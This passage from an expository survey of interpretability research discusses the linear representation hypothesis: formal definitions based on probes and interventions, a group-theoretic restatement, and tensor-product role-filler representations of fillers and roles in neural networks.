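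This code is a sum like the one in the toy model's equation, with 1 and 0.1 as the two "directions". It therefore satisfies the rule that features add up, and fails only the requirement that a linear function can recover them, which Olah had hesitated to include. Elhage and colleagues had thought networks unlikely to use such codes widely. The GRU result shows that these codes can arise in training, but it is weak evidence of how common they are in transformers.

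### Forming a representation and using it

Lee and colleagues want to replace the general hypothesis with claims that each cover one model, layer, feature and input distribution. Their definition sets separate conditions for forming a representation and for using it.

For formation, a researcher chooses a loss ℓ that measures the error of a prediction, and a tolerance ε. If h(x) is the activation vector for input x and y(x) is the true value of the feature, the feature is linearly represented when some W and b satisfy

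E[ℓ(Wh(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε.

E is the average over the chosen distribution. For an ordinary probe, this means that its error rate is no higher than ε. The claim about use also requires that intervening on the feature in h(x) changes the output in the same way as a change in the feature itself would.

Unlike the weak hypothesis, a claim that follows this rule can be shown to be false. An example is the claim that "mine" and "yours" are linearly represented in the fourth layer of Othello-GPT, with at most 1 per cent error on random legal games. But a low error rate alone would not rule out the problems that control tasks were meant to detect. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted random word labels from ELMo's representations with 71 per cent accuracy, so with an error tolerance ε of 30 per cent, those labels would count as a linearly represented feature. Choosing ε therefore requires a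 baseline, such as random labels or an untrained network.

Linearity can also be tested statistically. Guo and colleagues (2025) compared real pairings of embeddings and attributes, such as gender, age and occupation, with shuffled ones, and found that a linear description fitted the real pairings better. Lee and colleagues accept that such tests give precise results, but point out that a better fit than chance does not show that a space has a linear structure.

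In an appendix, Lee and colleagues argue that Park's three notions can also agree outside the final layer if one vector v serves for all of them. Adding αv to h raises the reading v · h by α|v|². But this is true of any vector, and the calculation doesn't involve the model's output. In the two-dimensional example at the start, adding the mean difference also raised the reading along that difference, but it had no effect on the next layer. The calculation therefore connects reading a vector with adding it, but doesn't show that the network uses it.

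### Restating the hypothesis in 2026

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about representations is incomplete until researchers say which changes to the activation vectors count as mere changes of description. They express these changes as actions of a group, a set of transformations that we can combine and undo. If all invertible linear maps and shifts count, equal offsets stay equal, but angles and lengths can change. If only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling count, angles also stay the same. Lengths stay the same as well if we exclude rescaling.

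The transformer architecture limits this choice, because the function a model computes does not determine the angle between two of its key vectors. An attention head compares a query vector with key vectors by taking dot products. The query (2, 3) has scores of 2 and 3 with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we change the query to (2, 1) and the second key to (1, 1), the scores stay the same, but the angle between the keys falls from 90 to 45 degrees. A change to the weights can do this for all queries and keys at once without changing the model's output. This change leaves the residual stream alone, so the argument does not rule out comparing angles there.

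Yao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a study by Arditi and colleagues (2024) of refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues computed one mean difference, then added it to activations in one experiment and removed the activations' component along it in another. Doubling the vector doubles the change in the first experiment, which concerns a displacement with a definite length, but makes no difference in the second, which concerns only a line. Both experiments worked, but reporting them together as evidence for a single direction overstates what either one establishes.

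One reply is that researchers study an actual trained network, and its angles are real facts about it. Yao and colleagues agree, but say that researchers must check whether the angles recur across training runs before drawing general conclusions. Their framework shows which claims are comparable. In the dispute over the causal inner product, for example, the two sides need to agree on how to measure angles. The framework provides no new evidence about whether a given concept is linear.

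The other proposal changes the description of the activations themselves. A plain sum of concept vectors has what McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, call a binding problem. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same concepts and would have the same vector. They suggest that networks instead combine each filler, such as "cats", with a role, such as subject. Their formula, a variant of one that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, is

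W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where f is a filler's vector, r is a role's vector, and the tensor product f ⊗ r is a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. The matrix W and the vector b, which the variant adds, convert the sum of these tables into an activation vector. In the simplest case, each filler is a single number and W and b change nothing. If "cats" is 1, "dogs" is 2, the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the nouns in the two sentences give (1, 2) and (2, 1).

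*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) shows that offsets and linear probes both follow from this formula. Replacing the subject "actor" with "chef" adds the same vector whatever the rest of the sentence is, because the other terms cancel. A linear probe can recover each filler if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The onion-like code above doesn't meet this condition, because its roles are the single numbers 1 and 0.1.

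The formula also implies that a word can have more than one direction. "Chef" as a subject and "chef" as an object contribute different vectors, so a steering vector computed from subjects may not work for objects.

Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of six items. When they replaced a network's vector with the fitted one, the network still gave the correct output 99.97 per cent of the time on average. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in models designed to produce sentence vectors, and more than 60 per cent in large language models. They also repeated the analogy test with the input items allowed as answers. On the lists, vector arithmetic found the right sequence 99.2 per cent of the time, while word embeddings do far worse when input words are allowed.

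McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in seven large language models and tested whether it affects behaviour. For "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they edited the activations to move "clever" to the lawyer, and the network responded as it would to "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Their formula also worked for "scientist" as a subject when they had fitted it only to sentences with that word in other roles. This suggests that the models represent fillers and roles separately, rather than storing "scientist as subject" as one unit.

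Zhang and McCoy, however, specified the fillers and roles themselves, and every sentence in their experiments followed the same template. Their results show that the formula fits when the structure is known in advance, but they don't show which roles a language model uses in ordinary text.
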